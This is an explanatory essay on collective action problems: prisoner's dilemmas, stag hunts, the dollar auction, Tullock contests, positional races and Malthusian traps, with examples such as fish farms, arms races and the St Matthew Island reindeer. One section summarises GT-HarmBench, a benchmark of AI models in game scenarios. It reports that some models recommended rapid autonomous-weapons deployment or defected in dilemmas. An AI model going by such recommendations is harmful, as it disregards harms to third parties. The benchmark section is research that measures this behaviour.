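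Getting 301 owners to join is a separate problem. If 300 have signed and the pact needs one more, the next owner gains $1 by signing. If 301 have already signed, the next owner would earn $2 inside the pact and $301 outside it. Joining is therefore more like chicken than a prisoner's dilemma. Enough owners have to sign, and each hopes that others will. The pact also depends on members noticing when someone leaves, which may be difficult when one farm's waste costs each neighbour only $1 a month.

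### When the players will meet again

The owners decide about their filters every month, and repetition can make cooperation worthwhile even without a formal pact. Let w be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Suppose both players cooperate until one defects, and then defect for good. Someone who always cooperates expects R/(1 − w) in total. Someone who defects from the start gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperating pays at least as well if

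w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the standard payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. On the lake, where T is $999, R is $700 and P is zero, the threshold is 299/999, or about 0.30, if everyone stops filtering after the first defection.

A more forgiving strategy needs a higher chance of another round, w, to sustain cooperation. Tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. With the standard payoffs, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against it gets 5 (T) and 0 (S) in turn, instead of 3 (R) every round. Alternating gives a higher expected total unless w is at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is two thirds.

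Cooperation can break down when players know which round is the last. Players who think the game through have no reason to cooperate in the last round, because nothing follows it. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

Repetition makes cooperation possible, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. If w is 0.75, the expected totals for the whole series are:

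| | Other cooperates until betrayed | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate until betrayed | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| You always defect | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

This is a stag hunt. Starting with cooperation is the better choice for a player who is at least 20% sure that the other will cooperate too. If w is only 0.6, that threshold rises to 50%. Two parties with a long future together may therefore still need reassurance, even though neither would gain by cheating.

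Waldner and colleagues found little cooperation when they simulated repeated prisoner's dilemmas between learning programs. Some programs maximised their average payoff, and others imitated people by giving losses more weight than gains. Most pairings ended in mutual defection, even when the programs could remember the previous two rounds. The simulations show that learning from experience need not lead to the cooperative equilibrium, but Flood and Dresher's hundred-round game suggests that they are weak evidence about people.

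### How AI models play these games

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models, all from 2025 or earlier, on written scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, chicken and three other games. The first version had 2,009 scenarios and the current one has 1,535. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI. In one, a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended deployment and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits.

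Each model advised both sides separately. A pair of answers counted as a success only if it produced the highest total payoff, which happened in 61% of cases overall. The rate was 47% in the prisoner's dilemma, 57% in the stag hunt and 77% in chicken. In the first version, success in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 93% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The stories mattered as much as the payoffs. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the numbers, the models defected, which is the equilibrium, 91% of the time on average. The stories may have mattered because they mention harms to other people that the two players' payoffs leave out. A model that gives weight to those harms is in effect playing a different game from the one in the matrix. The success rate also doesn't measure how well a model would advise a client, because in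 a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers the client's own payoff whatever the other side does.

A further test shows why it matters which game the parties are in. Cobben and colleagues added text to the scenarios describing messages between the players or binding agreements. Both additions raised the overall rate of good outcomes, but in chicken they increased crashes from 6% of cases to 26% with messages and 38% with agreements, because models often went straight when the text indicated that the other side would swerve. You would expect this from the payoffs, since a player who is sure the other will cooperate has a reason to cooperate in a stag hunt but a reason to defect in chicken.

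### How one wrong payoff changes the game

Starting from the standard prisoner's dilemma, changing a single number is enough to produce any of the other three games:

| Change | T, R, P, S | Game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Cheating a cooperator is worth 2, not 5 | 2, 3, 1, 0 | Stag hunt |
| Mutual defection is worth −1, not 1 | 5, 3, −1, 0 | Chicken |
| Mutual defection is worth 4, not 1 | 5, 3, 4, 0 | Deadlock |

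An analyst can easily mistake one game for another by misjudging a payoff. One who forgets that a cheat loses future customers will overestimate T, the payoff from defecting while the other side cooperates, and see a prisoner's dilemma where there is a stag hunt. Someone who underestimates how bad a war would be may mistake chicken for a prisoner's dilemma, and expect both sides to stand firm when one of them would back down.

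Concern for the other player also changes the payoffs. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay on the blog Nintil, treats its cases as prisoner's dilemmas and argues that slightly less selfish players would get a different result. How much less selfish they must be depends on the payoffs. If each player in the standard game gives the other's payoff half the weight of their own, mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, cheating a cooperator 5, being cheated 2.5 and mutual defection 1.5, which makes the game chicken. Cooperation becomes the best choice whatever the other player does only when players give the other's payoff more than two thirds of the weight of their own. On the lake, an owner would run a filter voluntarily if he valued each dollar earned by any of his 999 neighbours at about 30 cents, which is a lot of concern for so many competitors but less than most people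 have for their families.

A description of a case often doesn't specify the payoffs, so the same short description can plausibly fit a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and chicken. When GPT-5.1 sorted 604 risks for GT-HarmBench, it matched each one to three games on average, though this figure probably overstates the ambiguity because the model was instructed to be generous.

Asking the parties directly is unreliable because they may have reasons to lie. A government that wants a weapon whatever its rival does can say that it would give the weapon up if its rival did, which makes a deadlock sound like a stag hunt. A fish farmer who intends to cheat will also say that he only needs to be sure of the others. Better evidence is what a party did when it knew the other side was cooperating and could have defected safely. If the farmer kept his filter running in a month when he knew everyone else's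 was on, reassurance may be all he needs, but if he switched it off, worry about the others was not his reason.

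## Recognising contests in which effort cancels out

In the games described so far, each player chooses between two options, such as running a filter or switching it off. In many rivalries, players instead choose how much money or effort to put in. Economists call such a rivalry a contest if players use up what they put in whether or not they win, and if their chance of winning depends on how much they put in compared with the others. Lawsuits, lobbying and promotion races are standard examples. If all the players double what they put in, their chances stay the same and they are all worse off.

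### The dollar auction

The economist Martin Shubik introduced the second example on Alexander's list in *The Dollar Auction game* (1971). An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay. Suppose bids rise in steps of five cents and it is A's turn:

| A's last bid | B's bid | A's result from quitting | A's result from raising, if B then quits |
|---|---|---|---|
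| $0.20 | $0.25 | −$0.20 | +$0.70 |
| $0.45 | $0.50 | −$0.45 | +$0.45 |
| $0.95 | $1.00 | −$0.95 | −$0.05 |
| $2.95 | $3.00 | −$2.95 | −$2.05 |

If A raises in the second row, the two bids add up to $1.05 and the auctioneer is in profit. In the third row, A does better by offering $1.05 for a dollar than by quitting. Each raise adds ten cents to what A will have to pay and wins a dollar if B gives up, so it is worth making whenever A thinks B is more than 10% likely to give up. This calculation is the same at every price, whether 20 cents or $3.

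Shubik liked to run the auction at parties. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes his remark that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon". He advised waiting until spirits were high and people had stopped calculating, so his guests were not a representative sample.

O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, worked out what two rational bidders would do if each knew how much money the other had. If both have $2.50, the first should bid 60 cents and the second should stay silent. The reasoning runs backwards from $2.50, which neither can beat. A bidder who has already bid $1.55 would pay another 95 cents to win a dollar. A rival who has bid less than $1.55 would have to pay at least a dollar more to reach $2.50, so he gives up. In the same way, a bidder at 60 cents would pay another 95 cents to reach $1.55,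 but a rival who has bid nothing would not pay the full $1.55. The auction ends at 60 cents, and the first bidder makes 40 cents.

O'Neill concludes that the dollar auction, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, traps bidders only if they are in some way irrational. But his solution is sensitive to their budgets. If both bidders have $2.85, the opening bid should be 95 cents, and if both have $2.90, it should be five cents. Bidders who are slightly wrong about each other's money could easily end up in a bidding war.

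Rational players can also escalate. Leininger (1989) confirmed that they should not bid against each other in a game like O'Neill's, but found that escalation can occur in equilibrium in a more general model. Ødegaard and Zheng (2022), in *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction*, describe an equilibrium in which two bidders keep competing and the one who is behind decides at random whether to raise. If the prize is a dollar and bids rise in five-cent steps, he raises 90% of the time. About 39% of the auctions that got a second bid would then bring in more than a dollar, and about 5% would bring in more than three. However, Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, proved that no equilibrium has an expected revenue above the value of the prize. If payments of three to five dollars were as common as Shubik suggests, his guests were probably overbidding.

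Spite is another possible cause. In *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues analyse players who care at least as much about the other's loss as about their own profit. If two such players have $2.50 each, one ends up bidding $2.50 and the other $1.50, a total of $4.

Nintil objects that dollar auctions hardly ever happen, and that one person who recognises the game can stop it by explaining it to the room. Explaining a prisoner's dilemma to the prisoners would not help them, so it matters which game you are looking at. But *Bubbles are rational* (2013) points out that a general refusal to bid is not stable, because if nobody else is going to bid, you can buy a dollar for five cents.

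### War of attrition

In a war of attrition, two sides try to outlast each other, and both sides' losses grow until one gives up. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model to analyse animals that display at each other without fighting, according to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*. Economists have since applied it to strikes and to firms in shrinking markets.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and each side loses 1 per unit of time it waits. No fixed waiting time can be an equilibrium. If both sides planned to quit after 3 units, either could win by staying a moment longer. So each side has to be unpredictable. The equilibrium follows from requiring that, at every moment, a player who is still waiting does equally well by quitting or by waiting a little longer.

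If the other side gives up at rate h, waiting for a short time t costs t and brings a chance ht of winning 10. The cost equals the expected gain when 10ht = t, so h = 0.1. Each side's planned waiting time then follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10. *The War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players* (2012) gives this result. The contest ends as soon as either side quits, which happens at a rate of 0.2, so it lasts 5 units on average. Each side therefore spends 5 on average, and together they spend as much as the prize is worth. Each has an even chance of winning 10, so its expected gain is zero.

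That is the average, but about 14% of these contests last more than 10 units, and in those even the winner loses more than the prize is worth.

People may fight less than this in practice. *Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2008) reports experimental wars of attrition in which players did not know each other's costs. They gave up sooner than the equilibrium predicts, particularly when they watched the costs mount on a clock. In a similar contest where both players paid their full bids, as in the dollar auction, players bid more than the equilibrium predicts.

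### The Tullock contest, in theory and in the laboratory

In the economist Gordon Tullock's model, a player's chance of winning equals their share of all the money spent, as in a raffle. If you spend x and your rivals spend y between them, your expected gain from a prize of 100 is 100x/(x + y) − x.

Suppose you have one rival, who spends 25. Spending 25 yourself gives you an even chance of winning and an expected gain of 25. If you spend 20 or 30 instead, your expected gain falls to about 24.5, so 25 each is the equilibrium. With n players and a prize of V, each spends (n − 1)V/n²:

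| Players | Each spends | Total spending | Each player's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As more players join, each spends less but total spending rises. If two players could agree to spend 1 each, each would have an expected gain of 49. But if one spends 1, the other does best by spending 9, which gives a 90% chance of winning and an expected gain of 81.

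Laboratory subjects usually spend even more than the model predicts. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed 30 studies in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, and 28 of them found significant overspending. The median excess was 72%, at which two players competing for a prize of 100 would spend 86 between them instead of the predicted 50. In one experiment he describes, the excess was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. At that last rate, nine players competing for a prize of 100 would spend nearly 300 in total.

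Some of the excess comes from mistakes. Sheremeta had groups of four compete for a prize of 120, for which each person would spend 22.5 in equilibrium. People who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, but people who could spend only 40 spent 21.0. Someone who picks a number at random will tend to pick a higher one if the limit is higher, so the overspending may partly reflect how much the subjects were allowed to spend. Some people also enjoy winning. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40% of the subjects still paid to compete, and those who spent more in that contest also tended to spend more when the prize was real.

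*Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that most of the model's predictions about what raises or lowers effort hold up, even though players overspend. Total spending rises with the size of the prize and the number of players, and weaker players spend less when they face a stronger one. The model is therefore a better guide to which contests will draw heavy spending than to how much will be spent.

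A threat of elimination should make players spend more, because someone who only has to outperform the others gains by reducing their earnings as well as by increasing his own. In a contest between four players for a prize of 100, this raises equilibrium spending from 18.75 each to 25 each, which uses up the whole prize. Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests* by replacing one of the four players from time to time. In some sessions they removed whoever had earned least in the latest round, and in others they chose the person at random. Players spent 25.4 on average when the lowest earner was removed, close to the prediction. They spent more, 27.5 on average, when removal was random, though the gap was statistically significant only after the early part of each session. The threat therefore reduced spending, but the four players together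 still spent about as much as the prize was worth.

### Positional goods and the rat race

In his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, the British economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" for things, such as a top job or a secluded cottage, whose value depends on how one person's share compares with other people's. Economic growth cannot provide these goods to everyone the way it can provide better refrigerators. Hirsch compared competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

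Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell, uses a pair of choices to show that some goods are more positional than others. Most people, he reports, would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house when everyone else has 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house when everyone else has 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday when others have six than two weeks when others have one. If people care more about their relative position in housing than in leisure, they will work too much and spend too much of what they earn on houses. Each family that buys a bigger house makes its neighbours' houses seem smaller, which is an externality in the same sense as waste from a fish farm.

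People can also end up in a race when nobody cares about status. In 1976 the economist George Akerlof described workers who share the output of an assembly line. Able workers choose a faster line than they would like, because on a slower one they would have to share with less able colleagues. The speed of the line serves as a test of ability, and keeping up with it exhausts the workers.

A law firm can create the same pressure if it wants partners who don't mind long hours. Suppose becoming a partner is worth $20,000 to a junior lawyer. A keen lawyer minds each extra hour as much as losing $20, and an ordinary one minds it as much as losing $40. The firm cannot tell who is keen, so it promotes people who work slightly more than 500 extra hours. Working that much would be worse for ordinary lawyers than losing $20,000, so they don't compete. The keen ones are promoted, but they give up about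 half the value of the promotion to prove they are keen.

Renée Landers, James Rebitzer and Lowell Taylor looked for this pattern in a 1996 study of two large American law firms. They asked junior lawyers how they would like to take the equivalent of a 5% raise. About two thirds chose to work 5% less for the same pay, about a quarter chose the money, and roughly one in ten wanted longer hours for even more money. In an ordinary job market, you would expect some firm to offer shorter hours to attract the lawyers who wanted them. Landers and colleagues argue that such a firm would also attract the lawyers least willing to work hard as partners. The findings fit the rat race well, but two firms are a small sample, and a firm may instead prefer long hours because each extra lawyer needs an office and training.

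### The two-income trap

Alexander's two-income trap comes from a 2003 book of that name by Elizabeth Warren and Amelia Warren Tyagi. Suppose 100 families want the 50 houses in a good school district, and the houses go to the families that can pay most. A family that takes a second job can outbid one that hasn't. If all 100 take second jobs and can each pay $1,000 more a month, the same 50 families get the houses and pay up to $1,000 more a month for them.

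Parents pay for schools when they buy houses. In a 1999 study of the Boston suburbs, the economist Sandra Black compared houses on opposite sides of school attendance boundaries, where the neighbourhood was much the same but the children went to different schools. Test scores that were 5% higher added about 2.5% to the price of a house. This supports the idea of a bidding contest, but the effect is small given the claim that the contest consumes a second salary.

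In 2007 the law professor Todd Zywicki pointed out a further difficulty in Warren and Tyagi's own figures. The figures compare a typical one-income family of the early 1970s with a typical two-income family of about 2000. After inflation, the second family earned about $29,000 a year more, but its mortgage cost less than $4,000 more. It also paid about $13,000 more in taxes and nearly $10,000 for child care. Housing therefore accounts for only about an eighth of the extra income.

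Zywicki's point weakens the argument for the trap but does not refute it. Taxes and child care are largely costs of having the second job, and after paying them the family had only about $6,000 of the extra income. The mortgage took more than half of that. But the comparison does not show that families took second jobs to buy houses. Many women wanted careers or could earn more than their mothers had, and couples with two salaries may then have bid up house prices.

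The loss to society is also smaller than in a war of attrition. The higher price of a house goes to whoever sells it, and the second job produces something useful. The number of good school places isn't fixed either, since a district can build more houses or improve its worst schools. Families are trapped only to the extent that they are competing for the best school in the area, since only one school can be the best.

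### Military arms races

If two countries each buy another hundred tanks, the balance between them may not change. The underlying problem, which political scientists call the security dilemma, is that what one state does to protect itself makes others less safe. Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article, "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

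Jervis measured whether attack or defence has the advantage by asking how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose the answer is 50 cents, and one country has spent $100 billion on its army. Its neighbour needs $50 billion to be safe. Even if the neighbour's forces could also attack, the first country would need only $25 billion to offset them. It already has more than that, so the race stops. If the answer is $2, the neighbour needs $200 billion, the first country then needs $400 billion, and they continue until one of them runs out of money.

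If states can also tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a peaceful government can buy fortifications, which cannot be used to invade, and a government that buys attacking forces reveals its aggressive intent. The most dangerous case is when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell why a neighbour is arming. In 1914, European governments believed they were in that position and hurried to strike first, though they soon learned in the trenches that defence was stronger.

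An arms race is a stag hunt if governments arm only out of fear, a prisoner's dilemma if each hopes to be the only one armed, and a deadlock if both want their weapons anyway, perhaps to use against a third country. Nintil describes two equilibria, one in which nobody spends on offence and one in which everyone spends everything on defence. Two such equilibria would make arms races stag hunts. In Nintil's view, the world is moving towards the better one, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that military spending rose every year from 2015 to 2024, by 37% in all.

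Biological weapons show how hard it is to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. The United States gave up its programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, so it evidently didn't think it needed such weapons to match a rival's. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. That looks like exploiting a cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma. But some Soviet officials reportedly believed the Americans were cheating too, and a player in a stag hunt who feared this would have done the same.

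Some governments may want an arms race to be expensive. Waniek and colleagues cite the widely held view that Ronald Reagan accelerated the arms race to strain the Soviet economy. A government with that aim would lose something if both sides cut their spending equally, even though the military balance stayed the same.

### Useful by-products

Effort in a contest can benefit society whoever wins. Sheremeta notes that economists usually treat spending on lobbying as waste, but in a patent race society may want the extra research. Suppose two firms each spend 25 on a race for a patent worth 100. If each unit of spending also gives other people knowledge worth 1.5, the race creates 75 in benefits that neither firm counted, and discouraging it would do harm. If the firms instead duplicate each other's experiments and keep the results secret, most of the second firm's 25 is wasted.

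Defenders of arms races can point out that the internet grew out of a network built for the US Defense Department. That benefit has to be compared with what the same money and engineers would have produced elsewhere. Funding research into computer networks directly might have produced the same network without also building missiles, though a government that didn't fear a rival might never have paid for it.

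### If everyone halved their effort, would the ranking change?

In a Tullock contest, a player who spends 30 against a rival's 10 has a 75% chance of winning. If both halve their spending, to 15 and 5, the chance is still 75% and together they save 20. On the fish-farm lake, halving the pollution would make the water cleaner and raise every farm's income, regardless of how the farms rank against each other. The farms benefit from the cleaner water, whereas the contestants benefit from no longer spending on effort that cancels out.

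If all contestants reduce their effort equally, their ranking can stay the same while outsiders lose. If two firms halve their spending on developing a vaccine, the same firm may still finish first, but patients will wait longer. If all the families bidding for houses halve their offers, the same families move in, but the sellers are paid half as much.

A cut can also remove the information that produced the ranking. If the law firm asked for only 250 extra hours, an ordinary lawyer would join in, giving up the equivalent of $10,000 for a promotion worth $20,000. The firm could no longer tell who was keen, and would probably start looking for another sign of keenness.

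Whether rivals can cut their weapons without changing their relative strength depends on how far the cuts go. In 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to scrap battleships and fix their remaining tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. This left their order unchanged, although the rivalry then shifted to cruisers. If two countries have 1,000 missiles each and one secretly keeps an extra 50, the cheat has a 5% advantage. If both then halved their official stocks six times, each would officially have about 16, and the hidden 50 would give the cheat about four times as many missiles as its rival.

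## Recognising a Malthusian trap

Unlike a contest, which needs at least two rivals, a Malthusian trap can form on an island with a single family. The idea comes from *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, which Thomas Malthus published in 1798. The trap requires two conditions. The first is that land is fixed, so output per head falls as the population rises. The second is that when income rises, people have more children or fewer of them die.

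### A worked example

Suppose income per head is 1000A/N, where N is the number of people and A is the level of technology. Total output is then 1000A however many people work the land, which is an extreme assumption but keeps the arithmetic simple. The population grows while income per head is above 1 and shrinks while it is below 1. If A is 1, the population settles at 1,000 people with an income of 1 each.

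Suppose that at this income there are 40 births and 40 deaths a year per thousand people, and that each extra 0.1 of income adds one birth and prevents one death. Then a better plough doubles A to 2:

| Years after the plough | Population | Income per head | Births per 1,000 | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.00 | 50 | 30 |
| 25 | 1,397 | 1.43 | 44 | 36 |
| 50 | 1,636 | 1.22 | 42 | 38 |
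| 100 | 1,867 | 1.07 | 41 | 39 |
| 200 | 1,982 | 1.01 | 40 | 40 |

Half the gain in income is gone after 20 years. Eventually the population doubles, and each person is as poor as before. If a plague instead kills half of the original 1,000, the survivors have an income of 2 until their numbers recover.

Nobody in this example breaks a promise or gains by cheating a neighbour. Even if the islanders shared every harvest equally and kept every agreement, the table would look the same, unless one of the agreements limited births.

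*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) gives a more general version. Output per worker is (AX/L)^α, where A is technology, X is land, L is the number of workers and α is between 0 and 1. Parents spend a fixed share γ of their income y on children, and each child costs ρ to raise, so each adult has γy/ρ surviving children. The population is constant when that number is 1, which happens at an income of ρ/γ, regardless of technology. Subsistence, in this sense, is the income at which people just replace themselves. It can be well above starvation if children are expensive or parents want few of them.

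Later marriage can therefore make people permanently better off. If it reduces births by five per thousand at every income in the example, births and deaths balance at an income of 1.25 instead of 1. The island then holds 800 people for each unit of A, and better ploughs still only increase the population. Five more deaths per thousand would raise income by the same amount. *Endogenous Fertility, Mortality and Economic Growth* explains that Malthus distinguished positive checks (starvation and other causes of death) from preventive checks (later marriage and lower fertility).

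### Two processes on the rat island

On Alexander's island, population growth alone would leave even identical rats hungry, and they might stop composing to look for food. But if the plants became more productive, the rats could go back to their art until their numbers caught up with the food supply.

Selection can remove the art even when no rats are hungry. Suppose a keeper gives the rats all the food they want and holds their number at 10,000 by removing young at random. At first, half the rats have an inherited love of art, and they raise 5% fewer young than the others because composing takes time away from the nest. The ratio of artists to other rats falls by 5% each generation, so after about 90 generations only 1% are artists, and more food would not bring the art back.

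| | Rats are identical | Rats differ in love of art |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper limits numbers | Plenty of food, art continues | Plenty of food, art disappears |
| Numbers grow freely | Hunger, less time for art | Hunger, art disappears |

The right-hand column assumes that artists leave fewer descendants. Zvi's *Moloch Hasn't Won* summarises the example as a Malthusian trap in which the only survivors are rats that do nothing but compete and consume. That outcome needs inherited differences as well as population growth, and those differences could favour artists instead. If females preferred composers, art would spread, much as the peacock's tail did.

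Competition for land doesn't always eliminate the slower breeders either. *Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy* (Chu, 2022) models two human groups that hunt and gather on the same land. Both groups survive if doubling one group's size relative to the other less than doubles its relative share of the land. If that share exactly doubles, one group can drive the other to extinction. Selection might even help end the trap. *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth* (Galor and Moav, 2002) proposes that the struggle for survival favoured human traits that contributed to economic growth, and that this eventually set off sustained growth.

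### When overbreeding is a collective action failure

Whether families would gain from an agreement to have fewer children depends on whose resources an extra child uses. Suppose 100 families of four share land that produces 400 units of food, one for each person. If one family has a third child, everyone's share falls by about 0.25%, but if every family does, it falls by 20%.

Now suppose that parents would accept a 10% cut in food per head to have a third child, but no larger cut. Each family has the child whatever the others do, and all of them end up worse off than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the families would all vote for a limit that applied to everyone.

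If each family instead has its own plot producing four units, a third child immediately reduces the family's food per head by 20%. The same parents decide against a third child without needing an agreement with other families. Parents who considered a third child worth a 30% cut would have one on either kind of land. The population would grow and food per head would fall, so they would be in a Malthusian trap, but it would not be a collective action failure because the parents would be getting what they preferred.

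The biologist Garrett Hardin made this distinction in his 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". He compared having children to adding cattle to a shared pasture, where the owner gets the whole benefit of each extra animal and everyone shares the damage. But he conceded that the public would have no reason to control births if each family had to live on its own resources and the children of improvident parents starved. He objected to combining freedom to breed with a welfare state that supports every child.

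Nintil applies the same idea to the rats. On a commonly owned island, they could agree on limits and punish cheats. On private plots, some rats could limit their own offspring and have plenty to eat even on a crowded island, as long as the others respected their property, which hungry neighbours may be unlikely to do. Private land also leaves some of the burden of large families to the next generation, since three children may have to divide a plot that was enough for two. An agreement between neighbours would not resolve this conflict between parents and children.

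### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, as emergency food for a small wartime station. The men soon left, and the reindeer had no predators. The biologist Dave Klein found about 1,350 in 1957 and 6,000 in 1963, but only 42 in 1966. Biologists have often used the herd as an example of a population that outgrew its food.

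The growth fits the Malthusian model better than the crash does. The Alaska Game Commission's *Caribou Management studies* (1958) put the herd's growth at 34% a year up to 1957. Later counts imply about 28% a year from then until 1963. Scarcer food may have caused the slowdown, but the early growth would also have been unusually fast because 24 of the original 29 animals were female.

Miller, Barry and Calvert argue in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* that the weather killed the herd. Klein had reported that the number of calves per 100 cows fell from 75 in 1957 to 60 in 1963, which would suggest growing hunger. Miller and colleagues traced the 75 to an unrepresentative sample and calculated that the ratio was about 60 in both years. The animals' average weights did fall, but only to those of mainland reindeer. A food shortage should have reduced the herd over several years,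 but almost all the deaths seem to have come in the winter of 1963–64.

The Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* describes how Klein and two climatologists later reconstructed that winter. St Paul Island, 200 miles to the south, had a record 140 inches of snow. On St Matthew, deep snow with a hard crust kept the reindeer from a food supply they had already depleted. Both accounts attribute the crash to the winter, but it remains unclear whether a smaller herd with more lichen would have survived it. Miller and colleagues point out that sparse herds elsewhere have also crashed in a single winter.

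Either way, the herd never settled at a limit where births and deaths balanced. The worked example also leaves out the danger that a growing population can damage its own food supply. The reindeer faced this danger, because eating the lichen was like reducing A.

### Technology and income before 1500

If the Malthusian model is right, societies with better technology before the Industrial Revolution should have had more people but not higher incomes per person. Ashraf and Galor tested this across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Their main measure of technology was how long ago a country's people took up farming, since an early start led to other advances. They also measured how suitable the land was for crops.

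For 1500, they estimated these effects in 31 countries:

| 1% increase in | Population density | Income per head |
|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began | +1.34% | +0.16% |
| Land productivity | +0.58% | +0.04% |

Neither effect on income was statistically distinguishable from zero. With so few countries, the true effect of an early start could be about 0.4%, still much smaller than the effect on density. The results for the years 1 and 1000 were similar. To check that early farming caused the higher density, Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that people could domesticate. This gave an even larger effect on density, but there were too few income figures to do the same for income.

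The test's weak point is its income figures, which come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. If he partly guessed them by assuming that people in the past lived near subsistence, the test is circular. Maddison denied doing so, and Ashraf and Galor found broadly similar results when they gave more weight to countries with better data. But Wu (2015), in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?*, cites newer estimates in which income per head doubled in England between 1270 and 1700 and almost tripled in the Netherlands between 1000 and 1500. In Italy and Spain it stagnated or fell.

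Long rises like these do not necessarily refute the model. DeLong (2026), an economic historian, added random plagues and good harvests to a simulated Malthusian economy. In one run, living standards rose for 500 years, crashed, and then changed little for another 400. The simulation shows that income need not stay close to subsistence under the model, contrary to what some critics expect. It also means that a few centuries of data from one country can hardly test the theory.

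Birth and death rates are a more direct test. Ashraf and Galor cite studies of England and Sweden in which higher income raised fertility and lowered mortality, though Wu notes that income and population growth were poorly correlated in England.

Late marriage seems to have been an important check there. In 1965 the demographer John Hajnal showed that women in north-western Europe typically married in their mid-twenties and many never married. A woman who marries at 26 instead of 20 and has a child every two and a half years will have two or three fewer children. In *The Population History of England* (1981), E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield found that marriage rates followed real wages with a delay, so hard times reduced births without a famine. Couples usually had to afford their own household before they married, so they, rather than their neighbours, bore much of the cost of marrying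 early.

### Bread and flowers

Wu accepts that living standards stagnated for most of history, but denies that Malthus explained why. He divides goods into bread, which feeds people and so raises the population, and flowers, which people enjoy but which do not affect population size. Population growth holds bread per head at subsistence but does not limit flowers per head.

Suppose people spend half their effort on each good, and start with one unit of each per head. Wu measures their standard of living by the square root of bread times flowers:

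| Change in productivity | Bread per head in the end | Flowers per head in the end | Standard of living |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Flowers double | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Bread doubles | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Both double | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Better flower-growing makes everyone permanently better off, but better farming increases the population until bread per person falls back to 1, which leaves fewer flowers for each person. Living standards therefore have no trend only if productivity grows equally fast for both goods. Wu finds it hard to believe that this happened by chance over the ten thousand years in which the output of subsistence goods grew a thousandfold.

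The two kinds of good had different effects. Wu found that in England in the three centuries before 1800, population growth responded to the price of barley and oats, the staple foods of the poor, but barely to the price of meat and other pasture goods. He also cites estimates that tea, coffee and sugar had added the equivalent of at least 16% of income to English welfare by the end of the eighteenth century, and that potatoes accounted for about a quarter of the growth in the Old World's population between 1700 and 1900.

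Wu attributes the stagnation to competition between groups. People tend to move from places rich in subsistence goods to places rich in luxuries, or to conquer them, and they bring their own techniques and tastes. This dilutes luxury wherever it flourishes. In northern Europe between 1600 and 1650, deaths in cities exceeded births by 0.33% of the urban population a year, but the cities still grew by 0.32% a year because people moved in from the countryside. With the values Wu chose for his model, luxury productivity could grow about two and a half times as fast as subsistence productivity without raising living standards. He did not estimate all those values from historical data, so the model shows only that migration could have been enough to cause the stagnation.

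Wu's co-authors Dutta, Levine and colleagues (2018) draw a different conclusion from a similar model in *Entertaining Malthus*. Their model also has one good that limits the population and another that doesn't. In an earlier version, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, they argue that living standards could have kept improving while food stayed at subsistence. If so, there may have been no long stagnation to explain.

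Defenders of Malthus can accept much of this. DeLong, though not replying to Wu, argues that a society with a strong taste for luxuries can have much higher living standards and still be Malthusian. The disagreement is then over what "Malthusian" means. Wu's model qualifies if the word means only that population growth uses up gains in food. But if it means that nothing people value can outlast population growth, the flowers are a counterexample, and art on the rat island could be another.

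### How rising income came to mean fewer children

The demographic transition is the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. The death rate usually falls first, so the population grows quickly until the birth rate falls too. The transition removes one of the two conditions for the trap, because people no longer have more children as they get richer.

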